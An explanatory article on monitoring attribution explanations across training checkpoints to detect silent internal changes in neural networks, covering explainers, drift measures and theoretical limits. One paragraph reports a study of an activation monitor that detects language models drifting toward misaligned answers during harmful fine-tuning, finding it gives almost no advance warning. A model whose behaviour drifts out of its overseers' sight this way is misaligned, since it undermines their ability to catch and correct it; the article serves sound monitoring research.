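# Monitoring a model's explanations during training as an early warning of internal change

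## What would be monitored, and why might accuracy not be enough?

Monitoring a model's explanations during training is a proposed way to detect changes inside a neural network that its accuracy does not show. Engineers save copies of the network as it trains, run one explanation method on the same inputs for every copy, and look for changes in the explanations. If the explanations change before the network's behaviour does, engineers have time to stop or correct the training. The few direct tests of the idea are recent and small, and most concern classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of categories.

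A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. At each step of training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs on a batch of examples with the desired outputs and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised data set, after the network has already learned something general.

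A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point during training. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) examines two small language models from the openly published Pythia family at seven checkpoints: steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. The early checkpoints are closer together because most of the changes the study tracks happen in the first 10,000 steps.

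To follow a network's progress, engineers keep some labelled examples out of the training data and measure validation accuracy, the share of those examples that each checkpoint gets right. This takes little compute and measures something people want from the network, but it counts only the top answer. A two-way classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 51 per cent therefore scores as well as one that gives it 99 per cent. Validation accuracy also covers only the kinds of input in the validation set, and it doesn't show how the network arrived at its answers.

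Interpretability research asks how networks arrive at answers, but it has mostly looked at finished models. Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) criticises this habit using an example from her own work. Her co-authors had found that text classifiers from different training runs fell into distinct clusters, which generalised differently. They could not tell from the final models alone whether the clusters were separate outcomes or one was an earlier stage of the other. Intermediate checkpoints settled the question by showing that models central to a cluster became more firmly part of it as training went on, while some others moved to the cluster that generalised better. Saphra recommends applying any interpretation method to several checkpoints to see whether its explanation still holds.

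### Representations and attributions

A network turns an input into an output by computing layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. The pattern of activations that encodes a given input is the network's representation of that input. One can monitor representations directly, but this proposal mostly concerns monitoring attributions. An attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) contributed to one output. The method that produces the scores is called the explainer.

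The simplest explainers start from linear models. If a model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, the contribution of an input is plainly its coefficient times its value. A deep network has no fixed coefficients, but it does have a gradient, the rate at which the output f changes when one nudges the input xᵢ. Putting the gradient in place of the coefficient gives gradient×input:

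aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, so it can miss an input's effect on the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. Moving x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, and so is the attribution.

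Their remedy is integrated gradients. It requires a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and it adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property the paper calls completeness. But approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per input.

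Three other explainers are common in the literature. An input's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average change in the output when that input switches from its baseline to its actual value, taken over all possible orders of switching the inputs one at a time. Occlusion replaces one input with its baseline value and records how far the output falls: aⱼ = f(x) − f(x with xⱼ set to its baseline). Grad-CAM, made for image networks, weights each activation map of a late layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then adds the weighted maps into a coarse heat map of the picture.

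These methods can disagree about the same model. Take a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with the inputs at 1 and 3 and both baselines at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients assigns the entire output of 1 to the first input, while Shapley values assign ½ to each, and they find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. Occlusion gives each input a score of 1, because removing either reduces the output to 0, so the scores add up to twice the output. A monitor therefore has to use the same explainer and baseline throughout, or it will record a change of method as a change in the model.

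### Explaining the same inputs at every checkpoint

Dhayalkar (2026) states the proposal most plainly, in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*. The method uses a fixed set of inputs, called a probe set, chosen before fine-tuning starts. After every epoch, it computes an attribution for each input, compares it with the previous epoch's, and averages the differences into one number. These numbers form a time series that one can plot beside the accuracy curve. Because the inputs never change, any movement in the series must come from the model. Dhayalkar tested this with 500 validation examples and gradient×input attributions on two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, fine-tuned for five epochs to judge the sentiment of a sentence or whether a sentence answers a question.

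The method is not limited to small classifiers. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) traces the attributions of failed answers by Olmo-3-7B-Think, a language model with seven billion weights, across twelve checkpoints from its later training. Eight are from supervised fine-tuning, one follows training on human preferences, and three are from reinforcement learning. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) describes a similar method that compares only two versions of a model, subtracting the old version's occlusion scores from the new version's on the same test data. In 45 comparisons of classical (non-neural) models, the results met a minimum requirement for a warning signal: some purely technical changes of setting left the ten most important features unchanged, while a change in the form of the model could redistribute the scores widely.

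All of this concerns explanation drift, in which the explanations of the same inputs change because the model has changed. More has been written about explanation shift, in which the model stays fixed and the distribution of its explanations changes because the inputs have changed. Explanation shift is a problem of deployment. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) explains that attributions are appealing there because new data usually arrive without correct answers, so nobody can compute the accuracy.

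*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) shows with a small example how explanations can change when predictions do not. A model adds two inputs. In the training data, the first is uniform between 0 and 1, written U(0,1), and the second is U(1,2). In the new data, the two ranges are swapped. The sum still has the same distribution, running from 1 to 3 and peaking at 2, so a check on the distribution of predictions would not detect the swap. (The paper gives this distribution as U(0,3), a slip that does not affect the argument.) Shapley values, which attribute a prediction to its inputs, would reveal it. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its training average. The first input's average Shapley value therefore rises from 0 to +1, while the second's falls from 0 to −1, and the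 two changes cancel in the total.

The detector that the same paper proposes works in three steps:

1. Compute attributions for held-out data from the original distribution and for the new data.
2. Train a second, simple classifier to tell from an attribution alone which of the two sets it came from.
3. Measure how well it does. If it cannot beat chance, the model is treating the new data as it treated the old. If it can, its coefficients show which features give the difference away.

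Mougan and colleagues tested the detector on a model trained on Californian census records from 2014 to predict whether a person's commute takes longer than 20 minutes. Explanations for California in 2018 were the hardest to tell from the originals and those for Puerto Rico the easiest, mainly because of citizenship status. The detector ignores changes in inputs that the model does not use, which a check on the raw data would flag. Mougan and colleagues state that it does not predict whether accuracy will fall. In the example with the swapped ranges, if the right answer is still the sum, the model is as accurate as before and the detector raises an alarm over a harmless change.

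Cloud companies offer this kind of check for deployed models, but access is limited. The tool described in AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* closed to new customers on 30 July 2026. On 16 March 2027, Google Cloud will shut down the explanation service that its check uses. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* lists the feature only as a preview. The companies call it attribution "drift", but they mostly measure explanation shift, since a deployed model normally stays fixed while its inputs change.

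### Four kinds of silent change

A silent change is an internal change that leaves validation accuracy within its usual variation. When Dhayalkar repeated the same ordinary fine-tuning with three random seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, so a real effect of a few tenths of a point would go unnoticed. There are four kinds of silent change to distinguish, because an attribution is more likely to reveal some than others.

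1. Moved reliance: the network stops using one input and starts using another that is correlated with it. Example: a classifier that recognised cows by their shape comes to recognise them by the grass under them.
2. Reorganised internals: weights and representations change, but every input still produces the same output. Example: two units in a hidden layer trade places, together with all their connections.
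3. Change off the validation set: behaviour changes, but only on inputs that the validation set lacks. Example: a spam filter begins to pass any message with a certain rare phrase, and no validation message contains it.
4. Early mechanism: the network builds a new way of solving the task before its performance jumps. Example: a network that has memorised a table of sums slowly forms a general method of addition, and its score on new sums rises only late (researchers call such delayed generalisation "grokking").

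The most favourable case for the proposal is moved reliance, where a model shifts its reliance from one input to another without losing accuracy. Suppose two inputs are always equal in the available data, and the model computes w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂. Every value of w then gives the same output and the same accuracy. Gradient×input attributes w·x₁ to the first input and (1 − w)·x₂ to the second, so if training moves w from 1 to 0, the attribution moves entirely from the first input to the second. This matters because the second input may be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. For example, a model that relies on grass to recognise cows may fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

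Dhayalkar planted such a shortcut. Each training example had a 0.8 probability of receiving an extra token at the front that corresponded to its label. On a separate set of 200 examples with these tokens, the share of the attribution that fell on the planted token peaked around the third of five epochs, while validation accuracy stayed high. The model's reliance had moved from the words of the sentence to the token, but the validation set could not reveal this because none of its examples contained a planted token. The measurement also depended on knowing in advance which token to watch, which nobody knows when a shortcut arises by accident.

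Many explainers are designed not to detect reorganised internals. A network with more weights than its task needs can compute the same function in several ways, and training may end at any of them. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it a defect if attributions vary for this reason, so they require that two networks with identical outputs on all inputs receive identical attributions. Gradient×input and integrated gradients both meet this requirement, but a comparison of the representations may show a large change. It is not obvious that such a change should raise an alarm, since the network's outputs are the same as before.

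Whether monitoring detects a change that affects only inputs outside the validation set depends on the choice of probe inputs. Probe sets are usually drawn at random from the validation data, so they have the same gaps. Explaining the probe inputs more carefully does not fill those gaps, so someone has to add inputs of the kind where a change is suspected.

Most of the evidence on early mechanisms comes from examining models' internals. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes one way to look for these mechanisms in language models, which is to plot each checkpoint's accuracy on a task alongside the similarity of its middle-layer activations to those of the other checkpoints, then find the steps where either curve turns sharply. This locates a change in the representation, but to give early warning, that change must also come before the change in accuracy.

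### When a change counts as early warning

A signal gives early warning only if it comes before the change in behaviour and before cheaper signals of the same change. The lead time puts a number on the first condition:

lead time = step at which behaviour changes − step at which the alarm goes off

A positive value means that the alarm came first. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) define it this way in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* and criticize earlier work on monitoring with attributions for testing whether attributions change, but not whether they change in time. Their experiments study explanation shift in a frozen graph classifier whose inputs gradually change (a graph is a set of nodes joined by links), but the paper gives the clearest account so far of why the alarm should come first.

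Suppose a classifier can recognise a graph from either of two patterns, A or B, and A slowly disappears from the data. The predictions stay correct as long as B remains, but the attributions start moving from A to B as A becomes less useful. The warning's lead is the time the model spends relying on its fallback, so a model without a fallback gives no lead. Szandala and Raczkowski checked this on thirty models that differed only in the random variation of their training. Each model outputs a set of labels that should include the right one 90 per cent of the time. Eighteen of the models could still classify well without A, and as A thinned out, their alarms came a median of 20.5 steps before the 90 per cent guarantee failed. For the other twelve, the median alarm came 3.5 steps after the failure. There was also no lead when both patterns vanished at once. The gradual case is another example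 of moved reliance, caused here by changes in the data, whereas in training it would be caused by weight updates.

The same experiments support attributions less on the second condition. A statistic that compares only how many links the nodes have, without using the model, led by a median of 8.0 steps, against 3.0 for the main attribution signal. Each had the lowest threshold that produced no false alarms on a harmless change. Thresholds matter a great deal in such comparisons because a more sensitive alarm nearly always sounds earlier. On graphs of real Bitcoin transactions with an artificial drift, the link statistic led by 32 steps and the attribution signal by 27, both with default thresholds. But the link statistic also gave false alarms in 2 of 15 runs where nothing had changed, while the attribution signal gave none.

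It is uncertain how much of this carries over to training. With a fixed probe set, the inputs don't change, so input statistics can't serve as a competing warning signal. Attributions would instead compete with numbers that the training program already has or can get with little extra computation, such as the loss, the size of the weight updates, and the model's confidence in its answers. Only confidence has a counterpart in the graph experiments, where the classifier's uncertainty never led at any threshold, which is mildly encouraging for attributions. Monitoring training also requires measuring the noise floor, the amount of drift in ordinary training when nothing of interest has changed, because an alarm set below that level will go off early in every run.

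A detector can be very accurate and still give no advance warning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor by Nghiem and colleagues that tracks a language model's activations during fine-tuning along directions associated with particular traits. The monitor distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly, even on new kinds of data. But it detected significant drift at about the same time as the model's answers became measurably misaligned, so its lead time was close to zero.

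The spacing of the checkpoints also limits claims about lead times. The Pythia schedule above has no checkpoints between step 10,000 and step 40,000. If an explanation changed at step 20,000 and the behaviour followed at step 25,000, both changes would first appear at the same checkpoint.

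## Which internal changes can an attribution reveal in principle?

Monitoring attributions can give early warning of a change only if the change affects the scores. Most explainers compute their scores from the function the network implements, meaning the outputs it gives for various inputs. Training can alter the weights and activations without altering this function, in which case the scores stay the same. When the function changes, the scores usually change too, but the size of their change is a poor measure of how much the network's behavior has changed.

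### Explainers that depend only on the function

Sundararajan and colleagues require that networks with identical outputs on all inputs receive identical attributions, and they call this requirement implementation invariance. They argue that an attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, and that this definition does not refer to how the network computes the output.

Gradients are implementation invariant because they are defined by the function's outputs alone. The gradient with respect to xᵢ is the change in f when xᵢ increases by a small amount h, divided by h, in the limit as h shrinks to zero. Software computes it by working backwards through the hidden layers with the chain rule. For a single hidden quantity z, ∂f/∂x = ∂f/∂z × ∂z/∂x. Two equivalent networks can have different factors on the right, but the product is the same because it is the derivative of the same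 function. Gradient×input multiplies this derivative by the input, and integrated gradients adds up such derivatives along a line, so both methods are also implementation invariant.

Occlusion doesn't use gradients. It is invariant because it subtracts one output from another, as You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. The same argument covers Shapley values, which average many such differences. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds SmoothGrad to the invariant methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at noisy copies of the input.

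Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can give different attributions for the same function, depending on how the network computes it. LRP treats the output as a total amount of relevance and passes it back through the network, using a fixed rule at each unit to divide it among the unit's inputs. You et al. give the example of the function x₁x₂x₃ at the input (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. The rule they examine splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, x₃ receives 12 and the other two inputs receive 6 each. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each. Occlusion gives each input 24 in both cases.

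Other LRP rules behave better or worse. The common ε rule gives the same scores as gradient×input in networks whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, which output max(0, z), according to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The z⁺ rule passes relevance only to units that contribute positively. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a layer that can be added to the image classifier VGG19 without changing its outputs, because the layer's contributions cancel out. With this layer added, the z⁺ rule moved nearly all the relevance to parts of the image that had no connection to the output.

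Grad-CAM can also break the property, because it builds its heat map from the activations of a hidden layer. Suppose a network scores two places in a picture at 0.8 and −0.4 and outputs their sum, 0.4. One version of the network encodes each score s with two ReLU units, max(0, s) and max(0, −s), and subtracts the second from the first. Another uses the single unit max(0, s + 1) and subtracts 1 later. Both versions have the same output as long as the scores lie between −1 and 1. Grad-CAM replaces negative values in its final map with zero, so the map is (0.8, 0) for the first version and (1.8, 0.6) for the second. Only the second version's map highlights the second place, even though that place lowers the output in both versions. Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* that networks with practically the same outputs can receive very different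 Grad-CAM maps.

An explainer without the property can react to internal changes, but engineers could not tell whether its scores had moved because the network behaves differently or because it encodes the same behaviour in another way. Some of these explainers also miss changes in behaviour. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) examined eight methods that use modified backward passes, including LRP, and found that the explanations of all but one (DeepLIFT) did not depend on the weights of the later layers. If fine-tuning changed only those layers, the heat maps could stay the same while the predictions changed.

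### A change that attributions show

Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ are equal in all the training and validation data, and between two checkpoints the model changes from f(x) = 2x₁ to f(x) = 2x₂. At the probe input (1, 1), the output is 2 at both checkpoints, but gradient×input goes from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values give the same scores with a baseline of (0, 0), because the model is linear. The change affects the output when the inputs differ. At (1, −1), for example, the output goes from 2 to −2, so a classifier that uses the output's sign would reverse its answer.

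The explainers detect this change because they evaluate the function at inputs that never occur in the data. Occlusion computes its scores at (1, 1) by running the model on (0, 1) and (1, 0), which validation never does. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, treat this dependence on inputs outside the data as a weakness. They prove, for a simple class of functions, that when all the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂, Shapley values provide no information about other predictions on that line, because changing the function off the line can produce any scores. This dependence is useful for a monitor, provided that inputs off the line may occur after deployment.

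The baseline has to differ from the probe input, because with a baseline of (1, 1), integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values would all be zero at both checkpoints. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, give an example with a feature that averages 2 and adds its own value to the output. Its average score is about 2 with a baseline of zero, which measures the feature's whole contribution, and about 0 with a baseline at the feature's mean, which measures only what it contributes beyond its usual amount. A monitor that uses average inputs as its baseline will therefore be least sensitive on typical examples.

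A real shift of this kind may still be ordinary. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found unstable feature rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public data sets. Retraining a model with a different random seed could make correlated features trade places. They also proved that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same under retraining and put every feature in order. They compared separate training runs, not checkpoints of one run, and mostly used decision trees. But their result suggests that the division of credit between correlated inputs depends partly on chance during training, which would make such shifts part of the noise floor.

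Plain gradient descent could not produce the shift in the exact linear example. When two inputs are always equal, their coefficients receive identical updates, so the difference between the coefficients never changes. The shift would require something that makes the updates differ, such as new data in which x₂ is a slightly better predictor. Scoring correlated inputs as a group, as *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) does, has been proposed as a remedy. This would stop credit from moving randomly between the inputs, but it would also hide the shift, since the pair would score 2 at both checkpoints.

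### A change that attributions miss

Take a network with two hidden ReLU units:

f(x) = 3 × max(0, x₁) + 2 × max(0, x₂)

At (1, 1), the hidden activations are (1, 1), the output is 5, and gradient×input, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give (3, 2) with a zero baseline. Now multiply the first unit's input weight by 10 and divide its output weight by 10:

f(x) = 0.3 × max(0, 10x₁) + 2 × max(0, x₂)

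The activations are now (10, 1), but the output is the same for every input because max(0, 10x₁) equals 10 × max(0, x₁). The attributions therefore stay at (3, 2). CKA compares the activations directly and would generally show a difference, because it is unchanged when all units are rescaled by the same factor but not when only one is.

This hidden change can affect what the network learns next. For a small training step, the change in an active unit's contribution is proportional to the sum of the squares of its two weights. That sum has risen from 1² + 3² = 10 to 10² + 0.3² ≈ 100. With the same error and learning rate, the next step would change the first unit's contribution about ten times as much as before. No implementation-invariant explainer can show this until the step has happened.

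Larger networks have far more freedom of this kind. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two linear layers, which compute W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. They took a random walk through such solutions and saw the hidden representations change continuously while the output stayed fixed. In one case they chose weights that made the representations of a set of items form the outline of an elephant.

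Braun and colleagues also found conditions that limit this freedom. Among solutions with the smallest possible weights, the training data alone determine how similar the representations of any two inputs are. Robustness to noise in the weights also restricts the representations, but robustness to noise in the inputs and low error on new data do not. Simulations with nonlinear networks agreed with the theory. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes training towards the restricted solutions, so large representational changes that don't affect the output are probably less common in training that uses it.

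### A false alarm

The opposite can also happen, with attributions changing greatly when behaviour has hardly changed. Start with f(x) = x and add a fine ripple:

f(x) = x + ε × sin(x/ε), with ε = 0.01

No output changes by more than 0.01. The gradient was 1 everywhere and is now 1 + cos(x/ε), which ranges from 0 to 2. It is 0 at x ≈ 0.974 and 2 at x ≈ 1.005, so a monitor using gradient×input would record that the first input had lost all its importance and the second had doubled in importance.

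With only one input, integrated gradients avoids this problem. Its single score has to equal f(x) − f(0), by the completeness property, so it moves by no more than 0.01. With two inputs this protection fails. Add a ripple to the function x₁ + x₂:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + ε × sin((x₁ − x₂)/ε)

Again, no output changes by more than 0.01. But on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x₁ − x₂ is always zero, and the gradient there is (2, 0) instead of (1, 1). The integrated gradients at (1, 1) therefore change from (1, 1) to (2, 0). Their sum is still 2, as completeness requires, but all of it is now attributed to x₁.

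Occlusion and Shapley values do not produce this kind of false alarm. Each score is a difference between two outputs, or an average of such differences, so if no output changes by more than 0.01, no score can change by more than 0.02. This is a good reason to prefer them in a monitor when there is enough compute to run them. Occlusion needs one extra run of the network per input feature, while the number of runs for exact Shapley values doubles with each additional feature.

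Günther and colleagues prove a general version of the ripple argument. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone would allow. Gradients are informative for linear functions, but completely uninformative for functions that may deviate from a linear one by tiny ripples. Enlarging the probe set doesn't help, because a function can have a ripple near every input in the set.

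Gradients become informative again if we know a limit on how fast they can change between inputs. The one-input ripple would violate any reasonable limit, since its gradient changes at a rate of up to 1/ε = 100. How closely trained networks resemble it is an empirical question. Günther and colleagues, whose theory covers only tabular data, cite earlier findings that image classifiers' gradients are often noisy unless the classifiers were trained to be robust. A monitor that uses gradients can check for such noise by explaining slightly perturbed copies of each probe input. If the scores vary as much between copies as between checkpoints, they are not evidence of a change in the network.

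### Does a changed score mean changed behaviour?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from a complete and linear explainer do not, in general, justify conclusions about what would happen if an input changed. People usually read attributions this way, for example taking a high score for income to suggest that a higher income would alter the decision. An explainer is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete and linear.

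The theorem makes two further assumptions:

1. The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the input where one wants to know the model's behaviour. A black image, for example, is far from almost any photograph.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

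Under these assumptions, a model with any given behaviour near the input can have any number as its attribution for the feature. Suppose a model has a single feature, with input 1 and baseline 0, and computes f(x) = x between 0.8 and 1.2. Completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0) = 1 − f(0), so it is 1 if f(0) is 0, 0 if f(0) is 1, and −2 if f(0) is 3. The model can reach any of these values of f(0) by bending between 0 and 0.8, which leaves its behaviour near the input unchanged. A model that decreases near the input, where it computes f(x) = 2 − x, also has an attribution of 1 if f(0) is 0.

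The argument extends to many features by linearity, since a model that responds to only one of them reduces to the single-feature case. The same examples apply to occlusion. Although occlusion is not complete in general, its score for a model with a single active feature is also f(x) minus the baseline output.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence for a test that must decide from the attribution alone which of two behaviours a model has. The test's specificity is its worst-case share of correct decisions for models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the same share for models with the second. By the theorem, the two add up to at most 1, which is what a coin flip achieves, while a perfect test would achieve 2.

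For a monitor, the two models are two checkpoints. If a score goes from 1 to −2, the function must have changed somewhere, as long as the explainer is implementation invariant and its settings are fixed. In the one-feature example, however, the function changed at the baseline, and the model's response to inputs near the probe did not change. If the baseline is a black image that nobody will ever submit, the alarm is useless. The response near the probe can also reverse without affecting the scores, so constant scores don't guarantee that the response has stayed the same.

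The theorem covers the worst case over all models in a rich class. Successive checkpoints are a special case because they come from the same run and differ by small updates. The proof does not rule out that attributions are more reliable for such checkpoints, but the theorem does mean that this reliability needs evidence.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten ordinary networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attribution methods could answer two questions about individual features: whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. A search for shortcuts depends on the second question. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

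Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that one should state the question precisely and then test it by running the model. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, vary that feature within a chosen range and see whether the output moves. If there is a limit L on how steeply the output can change, a change of size ε cannot hide in an arbitrarily narrow part of a range of width δ. They show that n randomly placed evaluations never raise a false alarm and detect the dependence with a probability of

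1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations are enough for a probability of 92 per cent. The number of evaluations needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a possible watermark, the estimate is about 20,000 evaluations for a probability above 90 per cent.

Direct tests work well for monitoring when someone already suspects a particular shortcut. In the example with two equal inputs, running each checkpoint on (1, −1) immediately reveals the shift and its effect on behaviour. For Dhayalkar's planted token, the equivalent test is to add the token to sentences and record how the predictions change. Attributions are more useful when nobody suspects a shortcut yet, because they cover all the input features at once. If one feature gains importance, engineers can test it directly before they intervene in the training.

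### What this means for the four kinds of silent change

Attributions can show that a model has shifted its reliance from one feature to another only if the explainer uses inputs on which the two features differ. The change in attribution must also be larger than the random variation in how credit is divided between correlated features.

An implementation-invariant explainer cannot detect reorganised internals if the function stays the same, even with more probe inputs or more precise computation. Grad-CAM's output may change under some reorganisations but not others. In the network with the rescaled unit, for example, the activation is ten times larger and the gradient with respect to it is ten times smaller, so their product is unchanged.

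A change in the model's behavior on inputs outside the validation set will show in an attribution only if it affects the inputs that the explainer uses. These are slightly altered copies of the probe input, blends of it with the baseline, or versions with some parts removed. None of them adds new content, such as the rare phrase that the spam filter has begun to let through. If the probe set includes a message with that phrase, the filter's answer to it will change, so simply checking the answers would catch the problem. The attribution would add only which words were responsible.

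Attributions may show a new mechanism once it begins to affect the output, even before accuracy changes. Suppose a network scores a wrong, memorised answer 4 points above the correct one, and a new mechanism raises the correct answer's score by 0.5. Accuracy stays the same, but if the baseline output is also unchanged, completeness requires the integrated gradients for the correct answer to rise by 0.5 in total. But the score rises by the same amount, and reading it takes a single run of the network. Attributions have an advantage over the score only if the new mechanism relies on different inputs from the old one. For addition it may not, since a memorised table of sums and a general method both need both numbers. While the mechanism is still forming and doesn't affect any output, only measurements of the network's internals can detect it.

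## How is change in explanations measured from one checkpoint to the next?

A monitor has to reduce thousands of attribution scores per checkpoint to a number that engineers can plot. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the probe set.
2. Fix which output to explain.
3. Compute an attribution for every probe input at every checkpoint.
4. Normalise the scores.
5. Compare each input's scores with its scores at a reference checkpoint.
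6. Average the results over the probe set.

Each step involves choices that can hide a change or exaggerate one.

### Which output to explain

A classifier computes one score per class, and each score has its own attribution. Dhayalkar explains the score of the correct label. This requires labelled probe inputs, but it keeps the explained class the same at every checkpoint, even if the model's prediction changes.

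Explaining whichever class the model currently predicts is riskier. For example, if the explained output is the cat score minus the dog score and it falls from +0.1 to −0.1 between two checkpoints, the explained output becomes the dog score minus the cat score. Every attribution then reverses its sign, although the function has barely changed. Keeping the same reference class for every checkpoint avoids this problem and doesn't require labels. Hemmat and Fatemi compare two model versions by explaining, for both, the class that the newer version predicts.

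For each failed answer, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* uses the same pair of tokens at every checkpoint and explains the difference between their scores. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to prefer such differences. A token's log-probability is its own score minus a term that depends on the scores of all tokens and is the same for each of them. This term cancels out when one log-probability is subtracted from another, so the attribution doesn't change just because the scores of other tokens have changed.

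### Dhayalkar's drift score

Let eⱼ be the attribution of token j in an input. Dhayalkar takes absolute values and divides by their sum:

ẽⱼ = |eⱼ| / (Σₖ |eₖ| + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The drift of one input x between epochs t − 1 and t is

dₜ(x) = 1 − ρ(ẽₜ(x), ẽₜ₋₁(x))

where ρ is the Spearman rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores. The drift of the model is the average over the n inputs in the probe set:

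Dₜ = (1/n) × Σₓ dₜ(x)

For m tokens without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σδ²/(m(m² − 1)), where δ is the difference between a token's two ranks. The drift is 0 if the order stays the same, about 1 if the two orders are unrelated, and 2 if the order reverses.

In a sentence of five tokens with normalised attributions of (0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04), swapping the scores of the top two tokens changes two ranks by one place each, so Σδ² = 2, ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9 and the drift is 0.1. Swapping the bottom two gives the same drift, although it moves only 0.02 of the total attribution from one token to another, compared with 0.20 for the top two.

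The problem gets worse in longer sentences. In a 20-token sentence, swapping the two most important tokens produces a drift of just 0.0015. Randomly shuffling the ten least important tokens produces an expected drift of 0.124, over 80 times as much, even if those ten tokens together account for only one per cent of the attribution. Much of the drift in a rank-based curve may therefore come from tokens with very little attribution.

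*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem when comparing different explainers on one model. For one film review sentence, the explainers highlighted roughly the same words, but their average rank correlation was 0.01. The researchers used Kendall's rank correlation, which counts the pairs of tokens that two rankings order differently, and got similar results with Spearman's. They recommend that researchers stop using rank correlation to judge explanations by their agreement.

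A rank correlation also misses any change that preserves the order. If the top token's share rises from 0.50 to 0.80 while the other tokens' shares shrink but keep their order, the measured drift is zero. A model could therefore come to depend almost entirely on a shortcut without any measured drift, if the shortcut already ranked first.

Dividing by the sum doesn't change Dhayalkar's drift score, because the tokens stay in the same order, but it does affect other quantities, such as the share of attribution on a planted token. It also discards the size of the scores. Attributions of (3, 2) and (6, 4) both become (0.6, 0.4), even if the model responds twice as strongly in the second case. A monitor can keep this information by recording the sum separately.

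Averaging over the probe set can hide a change in a small group of inputs. If 5 of 500 inputs have a drift of 1 and the rest have none, the average is 0.01. Dhayalkar suggests computing the average separately for each label, which helps if the affected inputs share a label. Averaging the attributions before comparing checkpoints can also hide change. If one input's attributions go from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and another's go the opposite way, the average is the same at both checkpoints, but comparing each input separately shows two large changes.

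### Signs, zeros and noise

Taking absolute values removes the distinction between tokens that support a label and tokens that count against it. Suppose the second token in the example, perhaps the word "not", has a score of −0.30 at one checkpoint and +0.30 at the next, so it first counts against a positive review and then in favour of it. The absolute values are the same, so Dhayalkar's drift is 0. With signed scores, the token would rise from last place to second and three others would each drop a place, giving a rank correlation of 0.4 and a drift of 0.6.

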